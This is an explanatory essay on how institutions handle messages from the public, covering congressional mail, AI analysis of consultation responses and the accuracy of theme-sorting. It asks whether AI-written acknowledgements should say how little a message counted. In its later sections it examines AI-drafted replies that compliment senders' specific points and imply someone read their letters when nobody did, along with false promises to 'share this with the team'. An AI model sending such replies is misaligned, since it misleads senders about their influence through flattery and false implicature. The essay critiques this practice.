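# Should AI systems that acknowledge people's messages say how little the messages counted?

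## What happens to messages that AI systems answer

People who write to a legislator, a company or a public consultation usually get an acknowledgement, a reply that confirms the message arrived, thanks the sender, and perhaps adds a few words on the subject. An AI system can now write a warm, specific one in seconds for every message that comes in. The message's handling, meaning what the institution does with it, is separate. Staff or software may discard the message, add it to a count, reduce it to a line in a summary, or pass it to someone who weighs it before deciding. The sender cannot tell from the acknowledgement which of these happened, because the same pleasant reply can go with any of them.

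Few writers have asked directly whether an AI system's reply should tell people how little their messages counted. But people were getting courteous replies to messages that had only been skimmed long before chatbots existed. The US Congress is a good example, because researchers have asked congressional staff in some detail what they do with the mail.

### One email in a congressional office

Suppose a constituent emails her representative in the US House to oppose a bill. *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes four stages in handling such a message. In the first, the office confirms that the sender lives in the district and sorts the message by what it asks for. The office separates requests for help with a federal agency, requests for meetings, and policy mail, which includes opinions about bills.

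Interns and junior staff nearly always do the next step, which is logging the message. The political scientist Claire Abernathy, in *Managing constituent correspondence*, reports what they write down, based on a survey and interviews with staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. Nearly all the offices (95%) recorded every letter and email, probably because their software did it for them, while 79% recorded phone calls and 9% recorded Facebook messages. Most offices (89%) tagged the issue that a message concerned, but only 65% noted which side the sender took. So in about a third of offices, this constituent's email would have been logged as a message about the bill, with no sign that she opposed it.

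LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, an article on a later survey of staff in 26 offices, gives "Pro/Con H.R. X" as an example of a log entry, where H.R. X is the bill number. An entry like that adds one to the count for or against the bill. This tallying records the sender's position but not her reasons.

In the third stage, the office produces the reply. A legislative correspondent, the staffer who drafts answers to policy mail, looks for a text on the subject that the office has already approved. If there is one, a colleague does a largely procedural check of the match and the letter goes out. If there is none, someone drafts a new text, which the legislative director and chief of staff almost always need to approve. In one study that the guide cites, 42% of members of Congress took part in approving new texts and 28% in approving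 the reuse of old ones. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, considers an average of under a week achievable for replies that reuse approved text and two to four weeks for new ones. In its experience, members who promote a target like this are often shocked to find mail that has waited three or six months.

Staff in the 26-office survey described these replies as thank-you letters. They saw them as a way to explain the member's positions and, as LegBranch reports, to keep constituents happy by acknowledging their effort. The reply the constituent gets will therefore depend on the topic of her email, and perhaps on the side she takes. Her arguments won't affect it unless someone writes her a new reply.

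The last step is the mail report, an internal summary that 92% of offices compile, most of them weekly. Abernathy found that 34% of offices listed every issue that had come up, 49% listed only the issues with the most mail, and 17% left issues out altogether. Only nine offices said they included the split between supporters and opponents. A quarter of offices included some of the constituents' own words, for instance when a letter was unusual or represented a large batch. Half of offices share the report with the member, the person the constituents wrote to, while 78% share it with the chief of staff.

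These numbers are more than ten years old, and offices vary widely ("there are 435 different ways it's done," one representative told Abernathy). The 26-office survey found much the same. The Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* discusses what appears to be that survey, by the researcher Samantha McDonald, and cautions that it covered only junior staff. Junior staff who log the mail may not know what senior staff do with it.

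Most of the mail is form email, which helps explain much of this treatment. An advocacy group writes the text, and the supporter adds a name and clicks. The guide on the Effective Altruism Forum reports a staff estimate that form email makes up at least 66% of incoming messages, and possibly as much as 90%. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Advocacy organizations are focusing on ease and efficiency when lobbying Congress*, an excerpt from its 2021 report on citizen engagement, gives 70% to 90%. These are rough estimates, but in both, form email is the large majority.

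A tally loses very little of a message like that, since the sender contributed a name and a side and the office has recorded both, or at least the name. According to the Congressional Management Foundation's *Practices on both sides of Member-constituent engagement are facilitating bureaucracy, not democracy*, offices usually count and answer form messages, but the messages seldom contribute anything of substance to policy. When the foundation asked congressional staff how far such campaigns sway an undecided lawmaker, only 3% answered "a lot". Still, staff often use volume to decide which issues get their attention. The harder case is the constituent who spent an evening writing her own letter, which enters the same database under the same tags and may well get the same reply.

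### Where AI has come in

By the summer of 2026, AI was doing part of this work. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes lawmakers and staff using it to sort constituent mail, among many other tasks. Both chambers have cleared Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has cleared Claude as well. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and roughly half are in use.

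House guidance allows staff to have a chatbot draft replies to constituents but forbids them to give it sensitive material such as constituent information, so the chatbot is not supposed to know whom it is answering. Staff also may not use AI to generate deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. None of these restrictions concerns what a reply tells constituents about their messages. No one the reporters asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining a staffer for breaking its AI rules, and most of the staff they interviewed did not know the rules. State legislatures often have no AI rules. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, uses AI for constituent email, speeches, policy research and bills.

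The reporting doesn't include a count of the offices that let AI draft their replies, so the scale is unclear. Sorting and drafting, which belong to the first and third stages of the old process, were already fairly mechanical, but AI changes how the replies look. A stock letter had to suit everyone who had written about a topic, and many recipients could recognise it as one. A language model can mention the sender's daughter, her town and her second argument even when no person has read about any of them. An attentive-looking reply is therefore much weaker evidence than it used to be that somebody paid attention.

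Companies have gone further than Congress in using AI to answer messages. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025), testimony to Congress by a political scientist, notes that customer service centres increasingly use chatbots for routine inquiries and round-the-clock support. For a routine inquiry, the reply is often all the customer wanted, and there is nothing more to disclose. There is more to disclose when a customer complains about a policy or suggests a change, and the assistant thanks her for feedback that may go no further than the chat log. Americans seem wary of chatbots in politics. In Neblo's 2025 survey of 1,001 adults, 21% thought an AI chatbot on a member of Congress's website would be an effective way to engage.

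Language models can also handle product reviews and peer reviews. When customers post opinions of things they bought, the seller can have a model answer every post with thanks and a sentence or two about its content. Peer reviewers are experts who assess a manuscript for a journal or conference and send reports to the editor or chair who will decide on it. A model can condense several of these reports into a short digest for the editor, and each peer reviewer gets a note of thanks.

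Product reviewers and peer reviewers stand to lose different things. Other shoppers can read a product review even if the seller doesn't. A peer reviewer may have spent a day on a report meant mainly for one reader with a decision to make, and also for the manuscript's authors, who usually see it. If the person deciding reads only the digest, the report hasn't reached its main reader. Government consultations, where officials now use AI to analyse responses in bulk, are more like peer review than product reviews, since respondents also write for someone who is about to decide.

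### Why people read less of the mail

The simplest reason is volume. The average House office received an estimated 12,500 communications a year in the 1970s and an estimated 65,000 emails alone in 2020, according to the Effective Altruism Forum guide, and some Senate offices receive more than 25,000 items a week. If it takes three minutes to read a message properly, the House office would need about 62 hours of reading a week, or one and a half full-time people out of a maximum of 18. A Senate office with 25,000 items a week would need 1,250 hours, or 31 people out of a total staff of 35 to 60. So a typical House office could read everything if it made reading a priority, but a busy Senate office could not.

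Junior House staff in the 26-office survey described most of the messages they logged as poorly informed, badly timed or unrelated to anything the member was working on, which gives them little reason to pass the messages on to their superiors. Internal measures also favour answering messages over reading them. In Abernathy's data, more offices included the number of replies sent in their mail reports (54%) than listed every issue constituents had raised (34%). Neblo estimates that only about one American adult in seven contacts a member of Congress in a given year, but even that regularly overwhelms the staff.

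AI has now made writing easier for senders too. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, call one possible result "agentic flooding", which they define as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. Their definition of an agent includes an ordinary chatbot with web search.

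The researchers looked for cases in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to freedom-of-information requests and public participation. A language model with web access proposed 2,288 candidate services. Further model calls collected and criticised evidence on each candidate, and one of the researchers made the final decision. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, evidence that demand had changed, and a government or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified, fewer than one candidate in twenty.

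In 87% of the cases studied, a language model wrote the text and a person submitted it by hand. Requests grew longer or more complicated in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. In the German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

The study does not claim to prove that AI caused any of these surges. The third test shows only that a credible source blames AI (government officials in 58 of the 84 cases), not that the source is right. Demand for public services also changes with policy and the economy. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the volume figures begin to rise before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The search also looked only for surges, so there is no comparison with services where people use AI heavily but no surge occurred. Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require many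 separate bodies, in different countries, to have made the same mistake independently. That is a decent argument that flooding happens somewhere, but a weaker guide to how much, because officials who read the same headlines about chatbots do not reach their conclusions fully independently.

British news reports from November 2026 add similar testimony. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported on 9 November that councils, other authorities and caseworkers were struggling to handle more and longer complaints with no extra budget, and that many public servants blamed chatbots. A week later, Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload*, described a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales that was "only growing".

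Some of the coverage overstates the evidence. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* describes the researchers as warning that authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly. The study describes the effects so far as moderate and acute collapse as unlikely.

For the sender, how governments respond matters more than whether they cope. In 14 of the 84 cases, they made it harder to submit, for example by charging fees or blocking certain internet addresses. In 21 cases, they brought in AI tools of their own, including one that gauges sentiment across large numbers of comments on local plans in the UK. German and Japanese authorities dismissed some consultation responses in batches. Each of these measures may be a sensible way to keep a service running, but AI tools and batch dismissals also mean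 that fewer people read what senders wrote, and this affects senders who used no AI as well. In the extreme case, a chatbot writes the complaint, software sorts it, and another chatbot acknowledges it.

### Two facts a reply could disclose

An institution uses an AI system to acknowledge the messages it receives. The institution has discarded, tallied or summarised a particular message, or will do so, and nobody will weigh what the message says when making the decision it concerns. Should the acknowledgement tell the sender this?

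Handling disclosure means telling a sender what the institution did, or will do, with her message, so telling her how little it counted would be handling disclosure. AI disclosure means telling her that an AI system wrote the reply or took part in the exchange, which some laws already require. An institution can make either disclosure without the other. A representative's office could mark every reply "drafted with AI" and still leave the constituent believing that her representative had read her email and thought about it. An intern could write, without using AI, that the office has added her to the count against the bill and that nobody will read the rest of her letter. The use of AI in a reply also doesn't show whether anyone read the message. A chatbot may draft the answer to a letter that the legislative director read twice, and a person may sign the answer to a letter that nobody opened.

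Neither disclosure covers influence, meaning the difference her message made to the institution's decision. The institution often can't report influence when it sends the acknowledgement, because it hasn't decided yet. It can usually know much sooner how it will handle the message. For example, an office that routinely gives policy mail a topic tag and a stock reply can say how it will treat her email before she writes it.

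## What it means for a message to be tallied, summarised, read or considered

Ways of handling a message differ in how much of it they preserve. Suppose a tenant writes 400 words to her representative about a housing bill, giving her view, two reasons for it and a story about her landlord.

| Handling | What remains of her message |
|---|---|
| Discarding | At most, a record that something arrived |
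| Tallying | The topic and the side she took |
| Summarising | The points that fit the summary, usually without her wording or her story |
| Reading | All of it, but in one person's head, and only for a while |
| Consideration | Whichever of her points the decision-maker weighed |

Tallying, summarising, reading and considering a message don't quite form a scale on which each step includes the ones before it. Considering a message means weighing its content when making the decision it concerns, and a decision-maker can do that without seeing the message. If a briefing includes a tenant's point about deposits and a representative weighs it, he has considered her point without reading her message. An intern, meanwhile, may read all 400 words of the message, tag it "housing, pro" and forget what it said. The office has then only tallied the message, even though someone read it.

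Summaries also vary a lot in how much of a message they keep. RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025) describes a pilot with Hamilton City Council in New Zealand, in which the planning researcher Xinyu Fu used ChatGPT to extract the sender's stance, reasons, requested decision, tone and planning topics from each submission. That keeps much more of a message than a one-word theme does.

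A message's influence is separate from how it is handled. A legislator may read a letter twice, think hard about it and still vote the other way for good reasons. The sender then got the best possible handling but changed nothing. Messages that nobody has read can also decide a vote if the legislator votes according to the count.

### An invented example: 5,000 messages about one bill

In a made-up example, 5,000 people write to a legislator about a bill to cap late fees on rent, and 3,500 are in favour, so the tally shows 70% support. If one supporter had not written, the figure would be 3,499 out of 4,999, or about 69.994%, which the office would still report as 70%. Support would fall to half if 2,000 supporters had not written.

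One message can still change the decision if the count is close to a threshold. Suppose the legislator has privately decided to back the bill only if at least 70% of the mail supports it. Losing any one of the 3,500 supporters would then change the legislator's vote, so each supporter's message was decisive, even though nobody needed to read it. Few legislators can follow a rule that precise, and without one, a single extra supporter will almost never change the decision.

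Now suppose three of the 5,000 senders have noticed a mistake that nobody else has spotted. The bill protects tenants who are over 65 "and" disabled, but its sponsors meant "or", so the bill leaves out most of the people they wanted to help. Two of the three support the bill and one opposes it.

A tally adds two to the count in favour and one to the count against. The mistake has disappeared, however carefully the staff counted.

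A theme summary sorts each message under one or more headings, such as "cost to landlords" or "who qualifies", and reports how common each heading was. The three messages make up 0.06% of the total. If the summary puts them under "who qualifies" with a few hundred others, it might report that some people wanted clearer eligibility rules, and a legislator who reads that has no particular reason to check the word "and". The legislator will learn of the mistake from the summary only if whoever designed it included points that hardly anyone raises.

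A person who reads all 5,000 messages will come across the mistake three times and, if she knows the bill, will probably see that it matters. At three minutes a message, this takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. If she reads a random 200 instead, each of the three messages has a 96% chance of being left out, so she has only about a 12% chance of seeing even one (1 − 0.96³).

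If she does see one and the sponsors correct the word, the three senders have together changed the law. But any two of them might well have been enough, so it is hard to say what difference each message made. This makes it awkward to tell a sender how much influence their message had, even after the decision.

### How much people still read

Governments that use AI on consultation responses differ a great deal in how much of the reading they leave to people.

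Australia's government used AI to help analyse responses to its consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings. People still read and checked every response, according to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026). Staff removed identifying details before the analysis and reviewed all the AI output, and respondents could opt out. The entry describes the work as more efficient but doesn't say how much time it saved. Nelson City Council in New Zealand used AI in a similar way on 1,505 submissions about its long-term plan. Staff and elected members read all of them, and every submission form carried a notice about the AI trial.

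New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation received far more, with 22,821 submissions on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill. RNZ reports that a language model classified them as supporting, partly supporting, opposing or unclear. Staff then read a sample of 939 for themes and views on specific proposals, and looked at another 605 separately. So most submissions got only an AI tally, and staff read about 4% for themes. Andrew Royle, a deputy chief executive at the ministry, defended the approach by saying that most submissions made similar points. That defence is reasonable for the common points, but it doesn't help anyone who made a rare one.

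The UK has the best-documented tool, called Consult. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government, built it for public consultations. The government runs about 600 of these a year, and the team's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost of the usual manual analysis at up to £100,000 per consultation. In that analysis, analysts read some of the responses to draw up a list of themes, then go through every response and mark which themes it mentions. Consult generates the list from all the responses, officials edit it, and a language model marks which themes each response mentions. Officials can then use a dashboard to see how often each theme came up and open the original responses. In September 2026 the team was still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider roll-out in 2027.

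One of Consult's largest jobs so far was the Independent Water Commission's 2025 review of the water industry in England and Wales. The review drew 50,114 responses, about 96% of them through campaigns that four organisations ran. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Twenty-two hours is about a second and a half per response, so the experts can only have checked a sample.

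Not every response went through Consult, though. Many water companies, regulators and campaign groups sent long submissions that ignored the questionnaire, and the Independent Water Commission (2025) had its policy experts analyse these individually. There is a good case for this, since these submissions included a lot of extra material. But it means a water company and a swimmer worried about sewage could answer the same call for evidence and have their responses handled so differently that no single description of the process would have been accurate for both.

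Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) held a consultation on a new national AI strategy in October 2025. More than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the ministry used survey software and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, "to read through the submissions and identify common themes". Human reviewers then "validated and refined" the results. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost, in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, objects that the ministry did not make clear what this review involved. Unlike people who made submissions in New Zealand, Canadian participants cannot work out even roughly how likely it was that an official read what they wrote.

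Officials may well check less of the AI's work in future. Horton (2025), in *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations*, reports that Britain's technology department has promised that officials will always review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses into them. Yet the Scottish officials who tried Consult told its evaluators that they would prefer not to check every response. The UK's Department for Transport, which has its own tool, already treats a formal check of the sorting as optional.

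### How accurate the sorting is

Most of the published figures measure how well software sorts responses into themes. The usual measure is the F1 score, which compares the themes that the software gave a response with the themes that a person gave it. It combines recall, the share of the person's themes that the software found, with precision, the share of the software's themes that the person agreed with. If a reviewer marks a response with themes A and C and the software marks only A, recall is 0.5 and precision is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

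F1 = 2 / (1/0.5 + 1/1) = 2/3

Evaluators average this over all the responses, and a score of 1 would mean complete agreement.

In Consult's first live trial, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, officials checked the themes it had assigned to each of about 2,000 responses. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report an average F1 score of 0.76. The officials changed nothing for 60% of responses, and their corrections barely altered the ranking of themes. Human reviewers also disagree on this task. In an earlier evaluation, two of them scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes 62% of the time.

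On the water review, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 when compared with two groups of experts, and the groups scored 0.74 when compared with each other. The UK government also announced that Consult agreed with one or both groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This second comparison favours Consult, because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

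The largest test of Consult used a consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people checked 87,738 responses. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) gives Consult an F1 of 0.816 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. It found no meaningful difference between respondents with and without a disability. The two scores are hard to compare because the human figure comes from an earlier phase of the test, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes before the phase that produced Consult's figure. In a separate test on campaign responses, Consult scored below 0.5 in the earlier phase and about 0.86 in the later one, so the phase seems to matter a lot.

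Reviewers in these tests also saw Consult's answer before giving their own, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to come up with the same one independently. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives some idea of how much this could matter. It reports an F1 of 0.75 when the tool was compared with people who had sorted the responses independently, and 0.93 when it was compared with people who had corrected its output. The two tests used different sets of responses, so seeing the tool's output first may not explain the whole gap.

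Even with these discounts, the software seems to sort responses about as consistently as people do. But it can sort a message correctly without passing on what the message said. In the invented example, suppose Consult put all three messages about the drafting mistake under "who qualifies" and a reviewer agreed. Each message would get a perfect score of 1, even though the mistake had not been passed on.

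### What happens to rare points and minority views

The Scottish trial is the most useful evidence on how software handles points that nobody had anticipated. Both Consult and the reviewers could mark a response "Other" if it gave a reason missing from the list of themes. The reviewers did this 793 times and Consult 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", which the software had applied even though the person had given a reason.

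This overstates the number of lost points. Reviewers sometimes used "Other" for responses that were simply negative, or because they had overlooked a theme already on the list. They also concluded later that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list, which Consult condensed into the proposed list that officials then edited. So Consult had initially identified many of these points, though it makes little difference to the sender at which step her point was dropped.

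The benefits evaluation did better, as reviewers chose "None of the above" for only 4.5% of responses. The Incubator for AI takes this as reassurance that the list missed no common theme, which seems right. But when it checked whether Consult changed the ranking of themes, it left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question, because it reasoned that rare themes affect the overall interpretation less. With 5,000 messages, that would exclude any point made by fewer than 250 people. This is sensible if the aim is to learn what most respondents think, but it is a poor way to find a drafting mistake, which a single message can reveal.

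Besides the main themes, the transport department's tool looks for what the department calls "golden insights", points that matter for policy but that only a few respondents may have mentioned. In live use, the tool had already found 90% of the golden insights on the final list. But officials built that list by starting from the tool's output and reading a random sample of responses, and such a sample is unlikely to include a rare point that the tool missed. A stricter test compared the tool's themes with ones that people had identified independently. The tool found 75% of those (124 of 165), but the test covered only main themes. So it is still unclear how often the tool would find a point made by three people in 5,000.

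*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined how AI summaries treat minority opinions. Researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated an AI summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order in which a model received the opinions also affected the result.

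The scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48), though the best general-purpose model's correlation was only about 0.20. The study also compares language models with one another, so it doesn't show whether a hurried official would treat minorities any better. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may have improved. But the problem is still a concern, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites this line of research in calling for better ways to represent diverse views without collapsing them into false consensus.

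Critics made a similar complaint about Canada's published summary. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist argued that it softened blunt advice and hid disagreements. For instance, experts disagreed about how quickly and broadly to regulate AI, while the summary presented trust as a settled goal. Geist compared the summary with 32 reports from the government's expert task force, which ISED had analysed in the same way, not with the public's responses. He also used ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the reports, so he was partly comparing one AI summary with another. His comparison does not show that the models caused the softening, because officials can also write bland summaries without AI.

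The more telling problem with the summary of the public's responses is its lack of numbers. ISED acknowledged that people were divided between optimism and scepticism about AI, but it didn't give the size of either camp. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that the ministry claimed a success rate of at least 90% in categorising responses without explaining how it defined success. BetaKit later searched the responses for keywords, and its *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. A keyword count is crude, since someone who calls privacy fears overblown still counts as mentioning a harm, but it gives some idea of the proportions, which the official summary left out. A summary can therefore lose information that a plain tally of supporters and sceptics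 would have kept.

### Whether an AI summary counts as reading

If a language model has processed every word of a message but no person has, has the message been read? ISED's phrase about models that "read through the submissions" suggests that it has. The New Zealand MP Duncan Webb, by contrast, complained of "real people making submissions and computers reading them" when discussing the Regulatory Standards Bill.

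The best argument for counting it is that the alternative was often worse. The Department for Transport points out that its tool processes every response, whereas people sometimes analyse only a sample of a large consultation. Its guidance for manual analysis recommends drawing up the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. In the invented example, a sample of that size would miss the drafting mistake about nine times in ten, while a model that goes through all 5,000 messages has a chance to catch it. Fu also points out that models don't get tired, but adds that AI knows little about local circumstances.

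Even before AI, decision-makers rarely read the messages themselves. Interns and junior staff log the mail in congressional offices, and UK departments often pay consultants to analyse responses. In both cases the sender's argument reached the decision-maker, if at all, as a line in somebody's summary. AI might improve on this. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that US agencies already have to triage large volumes of comments, such as the 700,000 on an air quality rule. It proposes that AI group comments by issue, so that an agency could explain how it considered each significant objection. Public bodies with a legal duty to consider responses might find such a record useful.

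When messages are only summarised, however, no decision-maker reads the sender's own argument. A good argument persuades through its steps, but a summary usually reports just the conclusion and how many people shared it. A legislator who is told that 300 people worry about eligibility learns something about public opinion, but she may change her mind about the bill if she reads one letter that goes through the clause and shows who it leaves out. Webb adds that submissions, such as a handwritten letter from an 85-year-old, can convey deeply held experiences, and thinks that politicians need to read these themselves.

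An intern's summary loses most of this too, but an intern who is struck by a letter can show it to someone. Some congressional offices, as Abernathy found, quote constituents in their mail reports. Software passes on a sender's words only if its designers arrange for it. *Traceable by Design*, by Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, describes a system for European Commission consultations that ties every point it extracts to a verbatim quotation from the submission, so an official can at least see the sender's words next to the topic.

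Institutions can't always go back to reading everything, either. New Zealand's Treaty Principles Bill drew more than 300,000 submissions, and David Wilson, the Clerk of the House, told RNZ that no individual MP could read that many. At three minutes each, it would take one MP more than seven years of full-time work. Eddie Clark, a public law lecturer, replies that staff processed more than 100,000 submissions on a 2021 bill without AI, because they had the time and resources. Wilson is talking about one MP and Clark about a large staff, so both can be right. Clark's example shows that people can read all the submissions to a very large consultation, though governments may not want to pay for it.

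Keeping the word "read" for people seems clearest, because an institution can know whether a person read a message and the sender can understand what that means. If an AI system summarised the message, the institution can just as easily say so. The choice of word doesn't settle which treatment is better for the sender, though. Her message is put to more use if an AI summary alerts the bill's sponsors to the drafting mistake than if an intern reads every word and tags it "pro".

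## What an acknowledgement says and what it implies

Suppose the tenant who wrote 400 words about the housing bill gets this reply within the hour: "Thank you for writing about the housing bill. Losing a deposit the way you did is exactly the kind of problem this debate is about, and your idea of a 14-day deadline for landlords is a thoughtful one." An AI system wrote the reply. The office has logged her message as "housing, pro", and nobody there has read it or will read it.

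An acknowledgement can confirm that a message arrived, thank the sender, report what the institution did with the message, and promise to do something more. Philosophers call these speech acts because people perform them by saying something. A confirmation or report is false if it misstates what happened. Thanks can't be false, but they are insincere if nobody wanted the message. A promise is dishonest if the institution doesn't mean to keep it or has no way to.

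The reply to the tenant thanks her and compliments her. It doesn't say what the office did with her letter, and it makes no promise. If she concludes that somebody read the letter, that is her own inference.

### How the sender gets there

The philosopher Paul Grice explained inferences like hers in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In one of his examples, a man standing by his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open, but his answer would be pointless if he thought it was shut, so the driver concludes that it is open, or at least may be. Grice called this an implicature, something a speaker conveys beyond what the words literally mean.

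Hearers can draw these conclusions because they presume that the speaker is cooperating. Grice described this cooperation in a set of maxims, three of which matter for acknowledgements: speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for (quality), and be relevant (relation).

With these maxims, the tenant might reason as follows:

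1. The reply mentions my deposit and my 14-day deadline.
2. The office didn't need either detail to confirm that my letter had arrived. If it is following the maxims of quantity and relation, it had some reason to include them.
3. The reason can't be to inform me, because I was the one who told them.
4. The details make sense if the office wants me to know that someone took in what I wrote.
5. The office can see that I will think this, and it has done nothing to stop me.
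6. So it intends me to think that someone took in my letter, or is at least willing to let me think so.

The last step closely follows Grice's general pattern, including the words about being willing, so nobody in the office needs to have planned to mislead her. Grice was unsure whether he needed the rule against saying too much, but one point he made in its favour fits this case well. Surplus information can mislead people because they assume there is some point to it.

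Step 4 is the weakest. The office might have repeated her details to show that it had recorded them correctly, as a waiter repeats an order. (In this case it hadn't, and the reply preserves more of her argument than the log entry does.) Or it might have mentioned them just to be polite. According to Grice, when several explanations would make sense of a remark, the speaker implies only that one or another of them is true. Until a few years ago, nearly every plausible explanation of a reply like this involved a person reading the letter. Now a language model may have processed it instead, and a sender who thinks of that will infer much less.

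The reply gives her some reason to infer that someone will weigh her message before the vote, though less than it gives her to infer that someone read it. The office called her idea thoughtful. Under the maxim of quality, it should say that only if it has evidence, and it has none unless somebody there has thought about the idea.

Her inference only requires her to presume that the office is cooperating with her, and the office has good reason to expect that she will. This answers the possible objection that an office clearing its inbox isn't cooperating with her. The objection has some support in Grice, who considered treating conversation as a kind of contract between people with a shared aim and gave letter writing as an example that fits this badly.

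Speakers can also cancel an implicature by adding a clause. The office could have ended with "staff have not read your letter". That would be odd after a compliment, but it wouldn't contradict anything earlier in the reply, and she would no longer reach step 6.

### Five common sentences

How much must be true for a sentence to be honest depends on whether what it implies counts as well as what it states. Henry Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that speakers can often clearly foresee what people will infer from a true statement, and he found respectable opinion divided on whether speakers must make sure those inferences are also true. The table therefore separates what must be true for each sentence to be literally true from what a reasonable sender will probably infer, starting with the least demanding sentence.

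| Sentence | What the words require | What the sender will probably infer |
|---|---|---|
| "We received your message" | The message arrived | The institution has kept it |
| "Thank you for sharing your views" | The institution is glad to get such messages | Someone will find out what her views are |
| "Your views matter to us" | Views like hers can affect what the institution does | Her reasons count, as well as her side |
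| "I will share this with the team" | There is a team, a way to reach it and an intention to do so | People on the team will read it and could act on it |
| "We have carefully reviewed your comments" | Someone has gone through her comments with care | The decision will take them into account |

An institution can honestly send the first sentence whatever it does with the message, and it is useful because the sender then knows she needn't write again. Little more has to be true for the second to be honest. A company that invites reviews can honestly thank people for them even if it only wants the star ratings.

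"Your views matter to us" is vaguer, and whether it is honest depends on how the office handles the message. If an office counts letters for and against a bill and uses the count to guide its priorities, the sender's view does matter, though her reasons don't. But Abernathy found that some congressional offices don't even record which side a sender took. In such an office, most messages can matter only as a sign that somebody cared about the topic.

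Replies to product reviews often promise to share the customer's comments. Say a customer posts that the lid of her blender cracked after two weeks, and the seller's AI system answers, "Thank you, Maria! We're so sorry about the lid, and I will share this with the team." If the seller's software adds each complaint to a weekly list of faults that the product team looks at, this is honest enough. The team learns about the cracked lid, though not in Maria's words. If nothing more happens to her review after the reply, the promise is false. It misleads Maria and can also mislead other shoppers who read it under her review, some of whom may buy the blender because they think the company is fixing the lid.

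"We have carefully reviewed your comments" is the strongest claim, and the word "your" makes it hard to send truthfully in bulk. If New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation had sent it to everyone who made a submission on its bill, it would have been false for more than nine in ten of them, unless having software sort a submission by its stance counts as careful review. An institution whose software writes a detailed summary of every message has a better case for saying "reviewed", but "we" and "carefully" still suggest that people used their judgement. No person could have carefully reviewed a long submission if the reply arrives ten seconds later.

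### "Your obedient servant"

An institution could answer that this reading of its letters is much too literal, and that a phrase doesn't deceive anyone if everyone discounts it. People know that "your views matter to us" is a stock phrase, just as they know that "Dear" at the top of a letter doesn't express affection.

This defence goes back at least to the eighteenth century. *Kant's Casuistical Questions* (Ramsauer, 2026) reprints the puzzles that Immanuel Kant attached to his discussions of particular duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). One of them asks whether it is a lie to end a letter with "your obedient servant" out of mere politeness. Kant was strict about lying, but here he adds, "No one is deceived by it." The clergyman and philosopher William Paley used a similar phrase himself, signing the 1785 dedication of his book on moral philosophy, to a bishop, as a "most devoted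 servant". He classed such compliments as falsehoods that are not lies, arguing that they destroy no confidence because nobody placed any in them.

Sidgwick mostly agreed, but he thought these phrases had lost their meaning gradually. A man who "has great pleasure in accepting" a tiresome invitation is using words that probably once deceived people, but by now it would be over-scrupulous to refuse to use them. The difficult cases are phrases that have lost their meaning for only some people. Sidgwick's example is the reply "not at home", given to an inconvenient visitor from the country, who may not know that in town it can just mean that the host doesn't want company. He says common sense is "doubtful and perplexed" about such cases.

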